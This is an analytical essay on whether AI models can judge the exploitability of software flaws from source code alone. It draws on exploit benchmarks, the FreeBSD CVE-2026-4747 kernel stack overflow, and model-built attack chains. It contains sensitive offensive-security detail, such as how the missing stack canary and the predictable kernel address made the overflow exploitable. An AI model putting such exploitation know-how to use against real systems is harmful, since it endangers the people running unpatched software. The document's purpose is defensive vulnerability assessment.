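o3's report of a new flaw in ksmbd included a claim that an attacker could run code, but nobody demonstrated it. PHP's engineers knew of no way to run code through a flaw that later let attackers do so. In both cases, having the faulty code was not enough to determine whether it was exploitable. Exploitability also depends on how the program was compiled and the machine where it runs, and someone who reads only the source can establish some of those facts but not others.

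### Where the deciding facts are

*ExploitGym*, a May 2026 benchmark by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, separates these facts. It tests whether agents can turn each of 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel into an attack that runs code. Each agent received the source code with its build scripts, an input that triggers the flaw, and the compiled program with its launch settings. The facts sort roughly as follows for someone who has only the source and the build scripts.

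| What decides exploitability | Where the fact is | Can a source-only reader establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an attacker's input reaches the faulty line | Source | Usually, with enough of the code |
| How much of the overwritten memory the attacker controls | Source | Usually |
| Which defences the compiler adds | Build files and the compiler's manual | Yes, if the reader looks up both |
| Where each variable sits in memory | Compiled program | Only roughly |
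| Whether the system randomises memory addresses | System defaults and local settings | The default, but not a local change |
| Whether the faulty component is switched on | Deployment | The default, but not a local change |
| Timing, and what else is in memory | Running system | No |

The two source-only setups differ in the row on compiler defences because a read-only agent can open the build files, while a text-only prompt normally contains functions but no compiler options.

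Models seem to make few mistakes about the structure of code, at least in small programs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) had a DeepSeek model predict the output of 135 short Python programs step by step, then checked 1,257 claims in its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. All the errors were about values in a particular run, such as a miscounted length or number of loop passes, and they were rare (3.0% of claims about such values in one set of programs and 0.4% in the other). A kernel is far harder to read than a short Python program, so these error rates don't apply to kernels. The type of error is still relevant, because the size of an overflow is also a value in a particular run.

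Wang and colleagues also measured how much factors outside the source code matter by running every agent with standard defences switched off, then repeating the successful attacks with the defences on.

| Model | Flaws exploited, defences off | Still exploited, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 |

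The flaws were the same in both columns, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the faulty code alone. Chance may explain some of the drop, because the agents had one attempt at each task and might not have repeated every success even with the defences off. But the best model's 71% fall is far too large for chance to be the main cause.

Most defences are on by default in modern systems, so a reader who assumes they are present will usually be right. However, that assumption would have been wrong for one of the best-documented flaws of 2026.

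### The FreeBSD overflow

FreeBSD (2026) announced CVE-2026-4747 on 26 March and listed all its supported versions as affected. This is the overflow from Fort's test, which Mythos Preview had found and exploited as an agent that could run code.

A reader can calculate the size of the overflow from the source code alone. The function copies a login credential from a network request into a 128-byte buffer, starting at byte 32, which leaves 96 bytes of room. The only length check allows a credential of up to 400 bytes, so an attacker can write up to 400 − 96 = 304 bytes past the end.

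The buffer is on the stack, the region of memory where a running function keeps its local variables and the address it will return to when it finishes. Overwriting that address can let an attacker choose what code runs next. Compilers therefore often add a stack canary, a secret value placed in front of the return address. The function checks the value before it returns, and the program stops if it has changed. With a canary, this overflow would normally only have crashed the server.

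Carlini and colleagues say there was no canary because FreeBSD compiled its kernel with `-fstack-protector`, which protects only functions that contain character arrays. A stricter option, `-fstack-protector-strong`, protects more functions. The programmer had declared this 128-byte buffer as an array of 32 four-byte integers, so the compiler left the function unprotected. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at a predictable address, so an attacker doesn't need to find a second flaw that reveals kernel addresses. *MAD Bugs*, Calif's account of having Claude write its own exploit for the flaw, confirms both points.

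According to Carlini and colleagues, source code analysis might at first have suggested that canaries made the flaw unexploitable. They say that only trying to exploit it showed otherwise, which they see as a reason to write exploits when ranking bugs by importance.

I think the example supports a weaker conclusion.

The compiler option was in FreeBSD's build files, the buffer's type was in its declaration, and the compiler's rule about character arrays is public. A careful reader could have concluded from these that the function had no canary. The mistake would have been to assume it had one without checking. Running the program exposes a wrong assumption even when nobody has thought to question it, whereas a reader has to think to check each of a modern system's many defences.

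Qwen3 32B correctly rated this flaw as critical in Fort's text-only test, but a model that never considered defences would have given the same answer.

Other facts about the flaw were not in the source. According to FreeBSD's vulnerability database, code execution in the kernel is possible only while a module called kgssapi.ko is loaded. Someone reading the source can learn that the module is optional, but not how many servers load it.

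People with full access to the code also disagreed about who could carry out the attack. The database entry limits kernel code execution to "an authenticated user", although by its own description a client can trigger the overflow without authenticating. In *rpcsec_gss*, the note accompanying the fix, the developer markj (2026) wrote that an unauthenticated user could obtain remote code execution, and Carlini and colleagues agree. Whether an attacker needs an account is a basic question of reachability, and the answer greatly affects how urgent it is to install the patch.

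In Calif's work, Claude first worked out positions on the stack from a disassembly, which lists the compiled program's instructions. It got them wrong and corrected them using data from crashes. The errors would have made the exploit fail but would not have changed the verdict that the flaw was exploitable. Exploitability can be judged with much less precision than an attack needs, so models that can't write exploits by reading code may still be able to judge whether a flaw is exploitable.

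### What running the program adds

The usual argument for running the program is that exploitation is a long process of trial and correction. *POMA* (2026), a method for testing how well models verify exploitability, divides the work into understanding the flaw, planning an attack, writing it, interacting with the running program, and repairing whatever fails. A model can do only the first two entirely by reading the source code.

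Wang and colleagues add reasons specific to kernels. All the programs on a machine share the kernel's main pool of memory, so activity elsewhere changes what lies next to a buffer. Many kernel flaws depend on timing that an attacker can only partly control. The kernel's behaviour can also differ so much between versions and configurations that an attack has to be adapted to each build. In their tests with defences off, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of 193 kernel flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one.

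*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured where agents get stuck when exploiting known flaws. Each agent was given 41 flaws in V8, one at a time, with the patch, the source code and working builds, and all of V8's normal defences were on. Automatic checks recorded which of 16 capabilities the agent demonstrated, from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and controlling parts of its memory, to running code of the agent's choice.

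The eight public models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, got past V8's memory sandbox, a barrier that confines damage to one region of memory, and it did so for only one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. Many benchmarks, including CyberGym's main task, count a crash as success, so a model can score high on them with almost no ability to take control of a hardened program.

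Both benchmarks show that exploitation is hard and that defences matter. But every agent had a running program, so the results can't show how much of the agents' success came from execution. Like XBOW's test, both benchmarks also score agents on building an exploit, so an agent can fail despite judging the flaw correctly.

Running a program can also make an exploitable flaw look harmless, and reading the source can correct that impression. One of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym came with an input that crashed only a debug build, a version with extra internal checks. The release build reported an ordinary error. GPT-5.4 read the relevant part of the engine's source, guessed that a different kind of object would reach the same mistake, and tried it. The release build then read memory outside the object's bounds, and the agent eventually ran its own code, though only with the defences off.

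Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw non-exploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and exploited seven flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and exploited 15. Some of these judgments were probably right, because the benchmark doesn't have a known exploit for every flaw.

### Failing to exploit a flaw

A flaw that one agent fails to exploit may still be exploitable by a more capable one. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but when Anthropic asked it to exploit them, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and came close in another 29 attempts, gaining control of the processor's registers.

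These figures count attempts, so they don't mean that 181 different flaws were exploitable. The attacks targeted the engine's JavaScript shell, not the complete browser. But both models worked with the same flaws, and Opus 4.6, which was good at finding flaws but rarely able to exploit them, had found these itself. Anyone who had concluded from its failures that the flaws weren't exploitable would have been proved wrong within weeks.

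In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found many flaws in the Linux kernel that let an attacker write outside a buffer, many of which could be triggered remotely. After several thousand scans, the model had not managed to exploit any of the remotely triggerable ones, which they attributed to the kernel's layers of defence. It did build exploits that require existing access to the machine, in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two to four flaws.

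Six months later, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains from an unreleased research model. One was a zero-click RCE in Linux, which required no action from the victim. Another allowed code execution in Chrome after one click, and the rest affected Safari, Android's lock screen and Windows. The Windows chain was a remote denial of service, which stops a machine without running code on it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) adds that these were lab tests and that the reported flaws now have patches.

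None of this work relied on source code alone. The October chain may also use different flaws from the ones Mythos Preview failed to exploit, in which case those may still be unexploitable. But the chain does show that the best model's failure in April was poor evidence that Linux's defences would stop the next model.

A source-only verdict of "not exploitable" is therefore more reliable when it rests on a fact about the program, such as that no network input can reach the faulty line. If it rests only on the reader's failure to think of a way past the defences, a stronger model might still find one.

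### How well models rate severity

A severity rating combines exploitability with other factors, such as the damage an attack would do. Contractors agreed exactly with 89% of Mythos Preview's ratings in the 198 reports described earlier. But agents that could run the code had tested those flaws first, so the figure doesn't measure how well a model rates severity by reading source code alone.

The 89% also looks optimistic next to a larger sample. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. The model had therefore overrated the severity of about 31% of the real flaws.

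The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a sample of only high ratings includes the model's overestimates and leaves out its underestimates, while the 198 reports may have included lower ratings. But people look at the high ratings when deciding what to fix first, so the larger sample is more useful to them.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts duplicates and findings that maintainers have decided not to fix as true positives. A maintainer might decline to fix a bug because it poses no practical threat, and that bug would still count. VulnCheck, a security vendor, doubts Anthropic's later claim of a 91.4% true-positive rate because the public ledger contains more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This comparison only partly supports the doubt, since a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first. VulnCheck's stronger evidence is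 that, of five findings Mythos reported in curl, three were false, one was a bug with no security effect, and one was a vulnerability.

Mythos Preview rejected false positives better than many earlier models did, but XBOW found two faults in its judgement. Ziegler writes that the model was too literal and conservative, and it sometimes rejected a real flaw because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria. It also tended to overstate how much the flaws it did accept mattered in practice.

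The literalness also appeared in a test where models had to decide whether a script was safe to run against a client's site. Mythos Preview agreed with XBOW's labels 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5, although XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku. Mythos Preview often applied the rules literally when the labels reflected their intent. Judging exploitability also depends on rules that people rarely write down in full, such as what an attacker can be expected to know or do. Ziegler recommends giving the model an explicit description of the threat.

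### Predictions that somebody then tested

Korda and Evron built that kind of description into OpenAnt, the tool that selects functions by following calls from a program's entry points. After one model has flagged possible flaws, OpenAnt prompts a model to act as a remote attacker who has only a browser, with no access to the server, no administrator's password and no way to change the server's files. The model reads the code, works through several attacks, and records for each step whether it would work and what would stop it. An attack counts only if it harms someone other than the attacker.

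OpenAnt judges exploitability from source code alone, and this step cut its findings by 49.5%, from 376 to 190. Common reasons for rejecting a finding included code that cleans the input, login requirements, and attacks that would affect only the attacker's own data. OpenAnt then built a test environment for each remaining finding and ran an attack.

| Outcome of running the attack | Findings |
|---|---|
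| Confirmed | 144 |
| Inconclusive | 24 |
| Not reproduced | 13 |
| Error in the test | 8 |
| Blocked | 1 |

The attack worked in 76% of all cases, and in 91% of those where the test gave a clear answer. Claude Opus 4 did the simulation, and the result is good for 2025 models. It shows that a model can often recognise an exploitable flaw from the source when told what the attacker can do. All the command injection findings that reached this stage were confirmed, but there were few of them.

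However, a model also wrote the test environments, so a confirmed attack shows that the flaw is exploitable with settings the model chose, which might differ from those of a real deployment. Korda and Evron also never ran attacks on the findings that the simulation rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were real flaws. OpenSSL is the most worrying case, since the simulation reduced 28 findings to three. Assuming that an attacker has only a browser is sensible for a web application, but attackers can reach an encryption library in many other ways.

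Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran a similar sequence on short Python samples, with worse results. They took 654 files in which two conventional analysers had found nothing and had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, read them for flaws. It flagged 394. The same model then tried to exploit each one in an isolated container. It confirmed 120, partly confirmed 20, failed to trigger 208 and reached no conclusion on 46.

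The share of suspicions the model could confirm varied widely by type of flaw. It confirmed all 29 of its suspicions about weak random numbers, which often only required showing that the program used an unsuitable generator. It confirmed seven of 35 suspected path traversals and none of the suspected code injections, the type closest to RCE. The failure to confirm any code injections is weak evidence that the model was wrong about them, because the same small model had to build the attacks and may have lacked the skill. Pourleyli and colleagues also note that a flaw that wasn't triggered might be exploitable under other conditions.

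The difference between 76% and 30% doesn't show that attacker simulation works, because the two studies used different models and very different code, and the model in the second study only named weaknesses it suspected, without first arguing that an attack would succeed.

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes a system that gives a more precise verdict. After reading the code, the system classes a suspected flaw as exploitable, exploitable under stated conditions, a risk from a library that the program doesn't expose, or non-exploitable. It then tests the flaw in a container only if it has judged the flaw exploitable.

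Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known memory corruption flaws in Linux. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable, then tried to build an exploit for each that would give a local user extra privileges. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The model did not try the other 60, and it is unclear whether it ran any code while choosing.

These tests can show how often a model is right when it judges a flaw exploitable, but none can show how often it is wrong when it judges a flaw not exploitable. Wrongly rejecting a flaw may be the more harmful error because the flaw may then stay in the software, whereas wrongly accepting one leads to another test. No published test appears to have had models judge exploitability from source alone and researchers then try to exploit every flaw, including the rejected ones.

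Such a test would be hard to grade, since a failed attack doesn't prove that a flaw is unexploitable. ExploitGym's results could partly solve this problem, because its agents exploited many flaws with defences off but failed to exploit the same flaws with them on. Researchers could give a read-only agent the source, the build files and a list of the active defences, ask which attacks would succeed, and compare its answers with those results. The agent would definitely be wrong if it judged a flaw unexploitable that another agent had exploited with the same defences.
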